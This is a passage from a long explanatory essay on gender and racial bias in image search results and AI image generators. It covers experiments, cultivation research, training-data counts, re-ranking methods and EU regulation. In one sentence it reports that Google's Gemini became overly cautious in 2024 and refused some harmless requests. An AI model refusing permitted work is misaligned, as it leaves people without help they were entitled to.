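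Most participants knew nothing about perukers, so the page was nearly all the evidence they had. Suppose what someone already knows about a job is worth as much as having seen *k* people do it, and a page shows *n* more. A sensible way to combine the two gives the page a weight of *n* / (*k* + *n*). If someone's knowledge of nurses is worth 130 people, a page of ten pictures gets a weight of 10/140, or about 7 per cent. If their knowledge of perukers is worth five people, a page of ten gets 10/15, or about 67 per cent. These values of *k* are invented, but they show how a page can have a small effect on beliefs about nurses and a large effect on beliefs about perukers, even if people are equally gullible about both.

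The form of the question also affects the size of the measured change. Participants had to pick a man or a woman, so someone whose estimate rose from 48 to 52 per cent women would switch from "man" to "woman". A slider or a percentage would have recorded a change of four percentage points.

The hiring task also gave participants unusually little information. They saw two faces, with no qualifications, references or interview, and no one's job depended on their choice. An employer with a full application would presumably give less weight to a half-remembered page of pictures. The 25-point effect shows that pictures can influence a hiring choice when there is almost nothing else to base it on, and it is probably close to the upper limit for ordinary decisions.

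A later experiment, described in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, used a familiar job, financial manager. Researchers asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of people in that job. White men made up 85 per cent of the people it produced, although men of any race held only 44.3 per cent of these jobs in the United States. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people, a woman and a man from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw sets of three generated pictures, each set for 1.5 seconds, and chose again.

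The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4 to 38.2 per cent. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, it fell from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent. The difference between the two changes is about 7 points, far smaller than the effects for perukers, even though the pictures were just as one-sided. Participants knew that an AI program had made the pictures, but the pictures evidently still influenced them.

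### A small model of the loop

A simple model helps to show when these effects would add up to a loop. The numbers here are an illustration, not a forecast. Let *b* be the share of women that people believe a job has, *s* the share they see in the pictures, and *w* the fraction of the distance that their belief moves in each round:

new *b* = *b* + *w* × (*s* − *b*)

If the pictures match the belief exactly, *s* − *b* is zero and nothing changes. If the pictures show 5 points fewer women than people believe, and *w* is 0.07, the belief falls by 0.35 points. What happens after that depends on whether the pictures change as well. Starting from a belief of 50 per cent, the model gives:

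| Rounds | Belief if the pictures stay at 45% women | Belief if the pictures stay 5 points below the belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.65% | 49.65% |
| 10 | 47.4% | 46.5% |
| 50 | 45.1% | 32.5% |

If the pictures stay the same, the belief approaches 45 per cent and stops there. It keeps shifting only if the pictures keep shifting further in the same direction, as a loop requires.

In reality, pictures cannot follow beliefs so quickly, because people would first have to change careers or hire differently. If the pictures show 5 percentage points fewer women than the workforce, and the workforce moves only 1 per cent of the way towards people's beliefs in each round, the decline settles at about 0.04 points per round, an eighth of the earlier rate. The speed of the loop depends mostly on its slowest link, which is the effect of people's beliefs about a job on who ends up doing it, and no study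 has measured the size of that effect.

Even image results that match the workforce can change people's beliefs, because those beliefs may be wrong. When women hold 10 per cent of the jobs in an occupation, British people guess about 29 per cent on average, and an accurate page of image results would lower that guess by 1.3 points.

Multiplying 0.35 points by the number of searches someone makes in a year would be a mistake, because the 7 per cent comes from a single exposure and the effect may not last. The tenth page with the same photograph of a chief executive also adds less information than the first. Other sources, such as colleagues, relatives and the news, can counteract the influence of the pictures. If accurate information from everyday life carried nine times as much weight as the pictures, a 5-point error in the pictures would leave beliefs only half a point off, however many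 rounds went by.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that a bias can grow with repetition. In another experiment from the paper with the financial managers, people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, and then saw a program's answer, which was about 25 points too high on average. Over five blocks of trials, their estimates became about 5 points too high on average, and the error grew by roughly a point per block. They gave each estimate before seeing the program's answer, so they weren't copying it. People who saw answers from a program that was always right became more accurate.

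The same researchers built a complete loop. People who judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy were slightly more likely to say "sad". A program trained on 5,000 of their answers exaggerated this bias, calling 65 per cent of the groups sad. New participants who saw the program's answers became more biased over time, but those who saw other people's answers did not. This shows that such a loop is possible. But people do not usually answer a question themselves just before seeing a search engine's results, and the researchers did not test whether the bias lasted beyond the session.

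### Television and the long run

Television research covers the effects of years of exposure more fully. In the 1970s the communication scholar George Gerbner and his colleagues began to study whether people who watched a lot of television came to see the real world as more like the one on the screen. Their cultivation theory concerns patterns that recur across many programmes, rather than the effect of any single one. For example, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*, men outnumbered women by three to one on American prime-time television, and crime was at least ten times as common as in reality.

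Heavy television viewers tend to give answers closer to the world shown on television. A First Look, a website for students of communication theory, reports that heavy viewers estimated that 5 per cent of people work in law enforcement, while light viewers said 1 per cent. Researchers have found similar differences in how much people trust others, and have argued that television also encourages restrictive views of women's roles.

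The average effect is small but consistent. In *Television, Continuity, and Change*, Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2021) combined 3,842 results from 406 independent samples over five decades and found an overall correlation of 0.107 between television viewing and belief. Viewing therefore accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in people's beliefs. If viewing and belief both follow a normal distribution, about 53 per cent of heavier viewers would be above the midpoint in how strongly they held a belief, compared with 47 per cent of lighter viewers. The correlation was larger in small samples, which often happens when researchers are more likely to publish striking results, so the true figure may be a little lower.

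Critics and supporters have argued for decades over what this correlation means. Living in a dangerous neighbourhood could cause both fear of crime and heavy viewing, since people there have good reason to be afraid and to stay at home. Fearful people may also choose to watch more television. Following the same people for years would help to show whether the fear or the viewing came first, but A First Look notes a lack of such studies.

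The theory's supporters have a reasonable explanation for why the measured effect is small. Gerbner and his colleagues regarded cultivation as a process that affects a whole society. If light viewers pick up the view of the world shown on television from the people around them, comparing them with heavy viewers will miss much of the effect. But this explanation makes the theory harder to test, because a small difference between light and heavy viewers could then mean either a weak effect or a very widespread one.

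Social media is closer to image search than television is, and the figures are similar. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023), in *Cultivation and social media*, found an overall effect of 0.123 across 66 samples. The effect was larger for younger people and for exposure to specific types of content, and smaller in studies that measured active use. Image search involves both specific content and active use, since someone who types "nurse" is deliberately looking for something very specific. The social media figures therefore don't show whether image search would have a larger or smaller effect.

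The picture experiments establish cause and effect, but the longest follow-up, by Guilbeault and colleagues, lasted three days. The television surveys cover habits built up over years but cannot rule out other causes. The loop requires image results to have a long-term effect, and a small one seems likely, though nobody has measured it.

### Image generators that learn from the web

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from an enormous collection of captioned pictures from the web, then produce new pictures that people can publish there. Researchers can sometimes examine this collection, which makes that part of the loop much easier to observe than with Google, whose index is closed to them.

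In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find nearly 200 million people in a public collection of about 400 million web pictures with alt text. The software labelled 42 per cent of them as men and 35 per cent as women, and could not classify the rest.

They then took 2,261 of the social categories that Guilbeault and colleagues had searched for on Google, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each one, they compared women's share of the captioned web pictures with women's share of the pictures that two early versions of Stable Diffusion produced. Women's share of the web pictures accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation between categories in their share of the generated ones. For the image-text model CLIP, the figure was between 57 and 71 per cent.

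This is strong evidence that the programs learned from the web which words go with which gender, but it does not show that they reproduced the web's proportions. A generator that doubled every imbalance would still put the categories in much the same order, and could score just as high. The versions of Stable Diffusion had also learned from parts of a larger collection, which the researchers expected to be similar.

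Girrbach and colleagues also provide data that was missing from the 2016 argument over the teenagers. Among pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, Black people's share was 51 per cent higher than in the collection as a whole, Middle Eastern people's share was 206 per cent higher, and white people's share was 22 per cent lower. A picture of a Black person was therefore roughly twice as likely as a picture of a white person to have a crime word in its caption (1.51 divided by 0.78).

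Google was therefore right that the way people describe pictures online links Black people with crime more often. But a twofold difference is much smaller than the contrast between a page of mugshots for one group and a page of smiles for the other, so the wording of the query or Google's ranking probably widened the gap considerably. The comparison is rough because the collection dates from several years after Alli's search and its creators had filtered it. The race labels are also uncertain, and two people who checked a sample agreed only moderately well.

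### What generators show by default

If generators simply reflected the web, different companies' programs should produce similar people. They do not. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* reports a test from January 2026 of OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, better known as Nano Banana. Each program made 400 photorealistic pictures for each of four phrases that specify no gender. Software then labelled the faces:

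| Prompt | Men in OpenAI's pictures | Men in Google's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |

In 2021, about 53 per cent of the people in Google's image search results for "person" were women, but its image generator later produced 99 per cent women. The software classified about 96 per cent of the people from both Google's and OpenAI's generators as white. Both generators also produced young people, with an average age of 26.5 for Google and 31.7 for OpenAI.

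Differences this large, like those between DALL·E 3 and Ideogram, probably come from the companies' own choices. Companies can also overcorrect, as Google did with its Gemini pictures in 2024. Some of the skew arises before a program draws anything. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) reports that generators that use a language model to interpret the prompt were more skewed than those that don't. When the prompt was about a job, the finished picture matched the language model's assumption about gender, race or age 64 per cent of the time.

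The open versions of Stable Diffusion lean heavily towards men in pictures of occupations. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 jobs, ten mostly male and ten they classed as mostly female. On average, women hold about half the positions in these jobs, according to American labour statistics.

| Version of Stable Diffusion | Women in the pictures |
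|---|---|
| 1.5 | 23.0% |
| 2.1 | 22.7% |
| SDXL | 19.0% |
| 3 Medium | 29.9% |

The bias goes beyond exaggerating stereotypes. Women are 92 per cent of American hair stylists, but only 31 per cent of those SDXL depicted, and even in the ten jobs classed as mostly female, 58 per cent of all the pictures showed men. Gupta and Brown used software to label gender and checked only 50 pictures by hand, though the errors would have to run heavily in one direction to produce gaps this large. The table also shows that bias does not steadily decline as companies release new versions.

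Image generators also repeat some of the portrayal bias found in photographs. *The Digital Mirror* reports that 73 per cent of the women in DALL·E 3 and Ideogram's pictures of people at work were smiling, compared with 30 per cent of the men. Wrinkles or grey hair appeared on 16 per cent of the women and 30 per cent of the men, which resembles the age gap that Guilbeault and colleagues found in web pictures. The generated pictures date from spring 2024, and newer programs may differ.

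### Generated pictures in search results

The loop closes only if generated pictures reach people who search, and some clearly do. In September 2023, 404 Media's *First Google Search Result for Tiananmen Square “Tank Man” Is AI Generated* (2023) described a fake selfie of the man who stood in front of tanks in Beijing in 1989. Google removed it from the information panels in its results and said its systems might not always choose the best images "regardless of how those images are produced". Two months later, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Images of Singer Israel Kamakawiwoʻole Mislead Google Search Users* (2023), generated pictures of the Hawaiian singer were among the top results for his name.

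The best-known count comes from a single screenshot. PetaPixel's *AI is Muddying Google Image Search Results and People Aren’t Happy* (2024) reports that a user searched for "baby peacock" and judged only four of the 15 results to be real. PetaPixel repeated the search and also got several AI-generated pictures. Like Alli's video, the screenshot doesn't show how common the problem is.

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) provides a more systematic count for social media. In Spain, Germany and Poland, about 25 per cent of the top 30 search results on TikTok contained AI-generated imagery, compared with about 5 per cent on Instagram. More than 80 per cent of this imagery looked like photography. Because the two platforms differ so much, neither figure can be assumed to hold for Google Images. The figures also don't describe results for occupations.

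Search companies can affect how many of these pictures people see. The search engine Kagi lowers the ranking of pictures from websites with a lot of generated content, according to its *AI Image Filter for Search Results*. Other ranking software may unintentionally favor generated pictures. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) found that image-text models tended to rank generated pictures above real ones that matched a query about equally well. Training the models on generated pictures strengthened this tendency.

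Google has also shortened the route from image generator to search results by putting its own generator, Nano Banana, into its search engine. PPC Land's *Google brings image generation into AI Overviews as Google Images turns 25* (2026) reports that Nano Banana came to Search in October 2025, nine months before Google announced it for AI Overviews. In August 2026, an overview for a squash recipe included generated cartoons of the cooking steps, though the searcher had not asked for a picture. Google called this a small experiment and ended it within days, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews With AI-Generated Images In The Wild (Test Paused)* (2026). The version of Nano Banana in Search may differ from the one that drew 99 per cent women for "a person", so that percentage may not apply to what searchers get.

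The evidence is mixed on whether bias grows when image generators learn from one another's pictures. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) describes a loop in which one program draws a person, another describes the picture, and the description becomes the next prompt. The people drawn drifted towards being young, light-skinned and female. Stable Diffusion's pictures of most jobs lean towards men instead, so repetition need not always favour men.

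In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced increasing shares of the photographs in two standard collections with pictures from Stable Diffusion, then trained new models on the mixtures. Bias did not rise consistently, and on some tasks it fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that blurry faces in the generated pictures may be part of the reason, since they give a model little information about gender. If so, the reduction could disappear as generators get better at drawing faces.

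## What image results should show, and what has been changed

If image results even slightly affect what people believe about a job, a search company's choice of pictures matters to people other than the searcher. Kay and colleagues described three ways a company could design results for occupations. It could keep or even exaggerate the stereotype, match the proportions of women and men in the workforce, or show equal numbers of each.

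For "CEO", their figures turn these designs into 11, 27 or 50 women among 100 pictures. If the pictures of women and men appear in random order, someone who starts at the top will see the following:

| Design | Women in 100 pictures | Average position of the first woman | Chance that the first eight are all men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the stereotype | 11 | 8.4 | 38% |
| Match the workforce | 27 | 3.6 | 7% |
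| Balance the genders | 50 | 2.0 | 0.3% |

### What each design gives the searcher

Suppose a speaker wants a picture that an audience will immediately recognise as a chief executive. People tend to choose pictures that fit the stereotype, so the speaker will probably pick a man. The first design shows 89 men, the second 73 and the third 50. Kay and colleagues warn that a balanced page gives such searchers fewer examples, but the speaker needs only one picture, so the loss seems small.

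A pupil who wants to know who runs companies gets the most accurate impression from the second design, which matches the workforce. The 7 per cent coefficient from the 2015 experiment implies that a balanced page would leave the pupil's estimate of women's share only about 1.6 percentage points higher than this design would, and a stereotyped page only about 1.1 points lower.

A woman who hopes to see someone like herself does best with the third design, at least if she is looking only for gender. Most people in image results look 40 or younger, so a page with 50 young women may not help a woman of 55. A company could also set targets for race and age, but the groups quickly become small. Two genders, five racial groups and three age bands make 30 combinations, or about three pictures each on a page of 100.

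Kay and colleagues also suggest adjusting how the pictures show people. For example, a search engine could favour pictures of female construction workers that raters consider professional or competent. This would rank the costumed models lower, but the results would depend on what the raters consider professional. If they share the prejudice against natural hair, the adjustment could also rank Black women lower.

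### Objections to the three designs

Keeping the stereotype is the easiest design to build, and people choosing a picture for a presentation rate the results highly. A girl wondering whether to become an engineer and a female engineer whose new clients expect a man have different interests in what the results show. A company that knows its results are misleading and leaves them alone has put the convenience of people choosing pictures ahead of those interests.

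Matching image results to the workforce requires a judgement about which workers to count. The target for "CEO" could be 27 per cent women or less than 5 per cent, depending on whether the heads of small organisations are included. American figures are also a poor guide for a searcher in Japan, and comparable figures are not available everywhere.

This design would sometimes reduce the number of women shown. Google's results for plumbers in 2018 showed a much larger share of women than the trade employed, so matching the workforce would have removed most of them. The design would also carry the effects of past discrimination into the results, since employers' earlier decisions helped determine who holds these jobs now.

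The main problem with balanced results is that they can hide a real inequality. Someone who sees 50 women in 100 pictures of chief executives may conclude that little is left to campaign about. Kay and colleagues expect users to rate balanced results lower at first, but suggest that the ratings might recover as people come to see the job as more equal. That recovery would depend on the long-term effects that cultivation theory predicts, which have been small in studies of television.

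Google's public statements imply a fourth target, which is to match the mix of pictures on the web. Its advantage is that the company would not have to decide what society should look like, but only Google could check whether its results met the target.

### Searches with no benchmark

None of the designs can determine what a search engine should show for "three black teenagers". The query already specifies race, and labour statistics provide no benchmark for how many of the teenagers should be smiling. Arrest figures are not a suitable benchmark for the share of mugshots, because the searcher did not ask about crime.

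One way to test for bias without a benchmark is to compare parallel queries. If a search for three white teenagers returns hardly any mugshots, a search for three Black teenagers should not return a page of them. This test would have caught the problem in 2016, but two pages full of mugshots would also pass. The comparison can also mislead when people use the words differently, as with "white couples" and "black couples".

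Google writes in its *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) that it tries to avoid shocking or harmful results when users are not deliberately looking for them. Even with SafeSearch off, it ranks explicit pictures lower if they seem irrelevant to the query. Google could likewise rank mugshots lower when a query doesn't mention crime, and still return them to people who type "mugshots". Danny Sullivan suggested something similar in 2016, before he joined the company.

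Extending the principle would take more judgement than filtering pornography. Software can recognise nudity fairly well, and most people agree on what it is. But people might disagree about whether a photograph of teenagers at a protest, or of a young man being arrested at one, is degrading or admirable.

### Whether the repair of "CEO" lasted

Google seems to have moved towards matching the workforce for at least one query, "CEO". According to the University of Washington, the company says it has fixed the problem that the 2015 study found. In *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* (2022), Feng and Shah tested whether the fix held when the wording changed slightly, and found fewer women for "CEO United States".

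Researchers searched for ten occupations on Google, Baidu, Yandex and the South Korean engine Naver, first by name alone and then with "United States" added, and collected up to 200 pictures for each query. The screenshots in their paper show almost all men for "CEO United States" and only men for "CEO UK", on both Google and Bing.

Feng and Shah call the longer queries "adversarial attacks", a term from computer security for inputs designed to make a system fail. But ordinary searchers add a country to their queries all the time, which makes the finding more important. Shah told the university that he wanted a systematic remedy instead of a "whack-a-mole" approach of fixing one problem at a time.

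The paper does not establish that Google adjusted the results for "CEO" alone. Adding a country to the search also changed the balance of women and men on the other three engines, whose owners had less reason to respond to American news coverage about Google.

Another comparison in the paper gives somewhat better evidence of a narrow repair. "CEO" and "chief executive officer" mean the same thing, but their results had noticeably different shares of women, especially with "United States" added. The gap shrank as Feng and Shah counted more pictures. But publishers may use the two phrases differently, and the full title is perhaps more common in official biographies.

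When Pew searched for chief executives in 2018, three years after the original study made the news, only 10 per cent of the people in the results were women. Any fix must therefore have come later or not applied to the wording Pew used.

### Re-ranking towards a target

To treat all queries alike, Feng and Shah designed three programs that rearrange pictures after a search engine has retrieved them. The most effective needs a target, such as 27 per cent women, and a gender label for each picture. It works as follows:

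1. Keep the first picture where it is.
2. Calculate the shares of women and men among the pictures placed so far.
3. Find the gender that is furthest below its target.
4. Take the highest-ranked remaining picture of that gender and put it next.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every picture has a place.

If the first picture for "CEO" shows a man, the program puts a woman second. Women now make up half of the pictures, so it adds men until they make up more than 73 per cent, and then adds another woman. The first four women are at positions 2, 5, 9 and 13.

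Only 11 of the 100 pictures show women, so the last one appears at position 39 and men fill the remaining 61 places. With a target of 50 per cent, the last woman would appear at about position 22. Re-ranking can therefore correct the top of the page, where people look most, but it can't add women to the list. A search company could add pictures of women from further down its results, though these would presumably match the query less well.

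The program also does not account for how a picture portrays someone. If the highest-ranked woman for "construction worker" is a model in a costume, the program moves her picture up the page. Kay and colleagues therefore limited their workforce design to cases where enough professional-looking pictures of the minority gender can be found.

The other two programs leave more to chance. The first gives every picture the same probability of swapping places with a random picture below it. The second protects the top results by giving the picture at position *i* in a list of *n* this weight:

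weight = (1 − *i* / *n*) / log₂(*i* + 1)

To get the probability of a swap, the program subtracts the weight from one and multiplies the result by a setting that controls how much it shuffles. With 200 pictures and a setting of 0.6, the first picture has a 0.3 per cent chance of moving and the tenth about 44 per cent.

Feng and Shah measured bias by comparing the balance of women and men with labour statistics after one picture, two pictures and so on down the list, then averaging the differences. They used a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. These are some of their results for Google, with both random programs set to 0.6:

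| Query | Original order | Random swaps | Swaps that protect the top | Target-based program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO United States | 0.172 | 0.144 | 0.160 | 0.021 |
| Biologist United States | 0.138 | 0.071 | 0.114 | 0.018 |
| Nurse United States | 0.115 | 0.128 | 0.124 | 0.066 |
| Truck driver United States | 0.056 | 0.088 | 0.087 | 0.007 |

The university's account calls all three programs successful for "CEO United States", but this overstates how well the random ones did. Random swaps lowered the score by 0.028 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.087 across runs. For nurses and truck drivers, both random programs made the results worse. Only the target-based program helped with all four queries, but it needs a benchmark, so it can't be used for a query without one, such as "three black teenagers".

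These scores don't show whether people would find the new pages less useful, because Feng and Shah measured only gender balance. In *Fairness in Image Search*, Dash (2023) tried to balance fairness and relevance in a re-ranking program for ten occupations. The program's results were fairer than those from random re-ranking or ranking by relevance alone, and Dash describes its relevance scores as competitive.

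Labelling the pictures is another practical difficulty. Feng and Shah tested five tools that guess gender from a face and considered only Amazon's acceptable. For some queries, even that tool found faces in fewer than half of the pictures, so they paid people to label those. Re-ranking by race would require guesses that are even more doubtful.

### Removing gender from an image-text model

Another approach changes how the software matches pictures to words. Wang and colleagues developed a method for CLIP, which represents each picture and query as about 500 numbers. Their program uses a measure called mutual information to estimate how strongly each number is related to whether a picture shows men or women. It then deletes the 100 most strongly related numbers from every picture and query, and ranks the pictures by how similar their remaining numbers are to the query's.

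The method reduced gender bias by 22 per cent on one standard collection and 18 per cent on another. Those percentages sound larger than the change a user would notice. Among pictures that showed only men or only women, men's share of the top ten fell by about three percentage points:

| Collection | Men before | Men after | Right picture in top ten before | Right picture in top ten after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
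| MS-COCO, 1,000 pictures | 63% | 60% | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| Flickr30K | 68% | 65% | 93.6% | 91.3% |

Accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Only the picture whose caption was used as the query counted as correct, so returning a different picture that a person would have accepted could lower the score.

Deleting more numbers made the search much less accurate. When Wang and colleagues removed 400, the program put the right MS-COCO picture in its top ten only 34.2 per cent of the time. The earlier example with two numbers per item shows why. "Nurse" was (3, 4), and the two photographs were (4, 3) and (0, 5). Deleting the first number leaves 4 for the query and 3 and 5 for the photographs. All three now point in the same direction, so both photographs get a perfect score of 1 and the program can't rank one above the other.

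Real pictures have the same problem on a larger scale, because the numbers that reveal gender also describe other things. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, 2023) found that gender cues appear throughout whole scenes and concluded that removing them all is largely infeasible. Some of those cues may also help software recognise objects. For example, if most kitchen photographs in a collection show women, deleting everything associated with women could make kitchens harder to recognise.

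Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce bias during training. A model learns partly by comparing a caption with pictures that don't match it, and in an unbalanced collection most of those pictures show men. The researchers chose mismatched pictures of men and women equally often when a caption did not mention gender. On Flickr30K this reduced bias by 11 per cent, but the share of searches in which the model ranked the right picture first fell from 41.4 to 35.8 per cent.

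They then tested the deletion method on Google pictures from the 2015 study of occupations. For many job titles, CLIP had matched pictures of one gender more closely than pictures of the other. Deleting the 100 numbers reduced the average difference by 42 per cent, but increased it for "doctor" and "police officer". A method that reduces bias on average can therefore increase it for particular searches, which matters because users see only the results for the query they typed.

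### Google's changes for skin tone

In May 2022 Google adopted the Monk Skin Tone scale, which the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk had developed. It published the scale for other companies to use and let people narrow make-up searches in Google Images by skin tone. It also promised a standard way for publishers to label pictures by skin tone, hair colour and hair texture.

The filter helps someone who wants to see how a lipstick looks on dark skin. Fashion was also the largest category among the everyday searches for people that Gleason and colleagues studied. But the filter helps only those who use it and doesn't change the default order of results, so people with dark skin still have to take an extra step to find results that others may get straight away.

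Gleason and colleagues searched in August 2022, three months after the announcement, and still found mostly light skin in the default results. The check was early and included no comparison with results from before the change, so it can't show whether Google had made any progress.

### Gemini's false pictures of history

Corrections for bias can go wrong, as Google's did in February 2024. Users who asked its Gemini chatbot for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 got some that showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for the founders of the United States and for popes produced similar errors. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February and began to restore the feature in late August.

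Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president then in charge of Search, explained the mistake in a blog post. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but had not accounted for "cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

Raghavan's post contains a sensible rule. People who ask for football players or a person walking a dog may well want a range of people, but those who ask for a Black teacher, a white vet or a scene from a particular period should get what they asked for. Under this rule, Google would show a mixture of people for "CEO" and the correct people for a historical event, though the rule doesn't specify how many of the chief executives should be women.

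The rule is also very different from Google's position in 2016. Raghavan did not defend Gemini's pictures as a reflection of the web. He could hardly have done so, because photographs of the German army in 1943 would not have led Gemini to produce them. The company had chosen a goal for the pictures and applied it where it did not belong.

Diversifying search results carries a smaller risk of this kind, although critics of re-ranking sometimes treat Gemini as a warning about any attempt to diversify results. A re-ranked page of photographs can give a false impression of how many chief executives are women, but it still shows real women, whereas an image generator can invent them too. The risk grows as generated pictures enter search results, and for historical queries even real photographs can mislead if the search engine promotes ones from the wrong period.

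### Putting different pictures on the web

Some people have tried to change the supply of pictures instead of the ranking. In February 2014, Getty Images and Lean In launched a collection of more than 2,500 pictures of women at work and at home.

Designers and editors who buy from the collection benefit directly, but Kay and colleagues point out that many people look for pictures on ordinary search engines. A picture from the collection reaches them only if a publisher buys it, describes it in suitable words and puts it on a page that ranks well.

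The later counts show no obvious effect on pictures of chief executives. Women's share of the people in Google's results was about the same in Pew's count, four years after the launch, as in 2013. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies counted differently and may have worded their searches differently. A few thousand pictures would also have to be used very widely to shift results drawn from the whole web, so the collection could have improved how women were portrayed without increasing their share.

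The Swedish designer Johanna Burai started the World White Web campaign in 2015 after a search for "hand" returned almost only white hands. She put free-to-use photographs of hands with other skin tones online and asked people to share them so that they would rise in Google's results. Campaigners had used the same tactic in 2004, when they linked the word "Jew" to Wikipedia.

Such campaigns use the existing ranking rules and need no permission from Google, so they appeal to people outside the company. But someone has to organise each one, and changing the results for "hand" doesn't change them for "face" or "baby". They also work best for a simple, popular query that journalists can explain in a sentence.

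### The European duty to assess discrimination

Since 2023 the European Union has been able to examine these choices from outside. Its Digital Services Act places extra duties on search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and only Google Search and Bing have qualified. According to the European Board for Digital Services (2026), the companies must assess every year the risks from the design, functioning and use of their services, including harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. They must then take reasonable and proportionate measures against those risks and publish their assessments.

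Google considered 39 possible risks for Search in its 2025 assessment. The closest to biased image results is that a service selects content "based on factors that result in discrimination". Another is that some groups are under-represented as contributors of content, which could harm minority businesses. This second risk could apply to a photographer whose pictures rank badly, but not to the people in the pictures.

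The chapter on Search deals at length with child abuse material, fake explicit images, scams, elections and privacy. Google gives figures for several of these topics, but none for the gender, race or age of people in image results. The chapter also does not mention the Monk scale.

Google does cite outside audits that support its other claims. One, led by Danaë Metaxa, found that search results for American election candidates did not exclude sources from the left or the right. Another, co-written by Roberto Ulloa, found that Google displayed less conspiracy material than its competitors. Both researchers have also published audits that found bias in image results, but the chapter on Search does not cite those.

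Google's main argument for restraint is freedom of expression. It counts images as ordinary search results, which it removes only in limited circumstances. It applies stricter rules to features such as autocomplete, partly because users may give them more credibility when Google presents them prominently. Users might well do the same with a grid of faces for "CEO".

Re-ranking leaves every picture available, so concern about removal is also a weak argument against it. Google describes ranking good material higher as a more proportionate response than taking bad material down. It could apply that reasoning to who appears in its image results, although it would still have to decide what counts as a good result.

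The Digital Services Act also requires an independent audit, as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) explains. But the Act does not specify how many women or Black people a search engine should show for any query, so the auditors have no figure to test image results against. They can check whether Google assessed the risk of discrimination, but this does not require them to count pictures.

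The Board's report, published in July 2026, covers the year to mid-February. Its section on non-discrimination, about two pages long, deals mostly with hateful content, barriers for disabled people and weak moderation in languages other than English, and does not mention image results. The Board also declined to name any company's measures as good practice, so Google and Microsoft have little guidance on what would be enough.

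The section does quote a broader description of the risk from Bing's assessment, in which Microsoft includes content "reflecting, reinforcing, or perpetuating harmful stereotypes, biases, or inequalities". On that wording, a company could not dismiss a skewed results page just by showing that it reflected the web.

The Act could be more useful as a source of data, because it allows approved researchers to request information from very large search engines to study these risks. If Google provided a sample of the pictures it considered for "CEO" as well as the ones it ranked highest, researchers could compare the two to measure how much of the skew came from the ranking.
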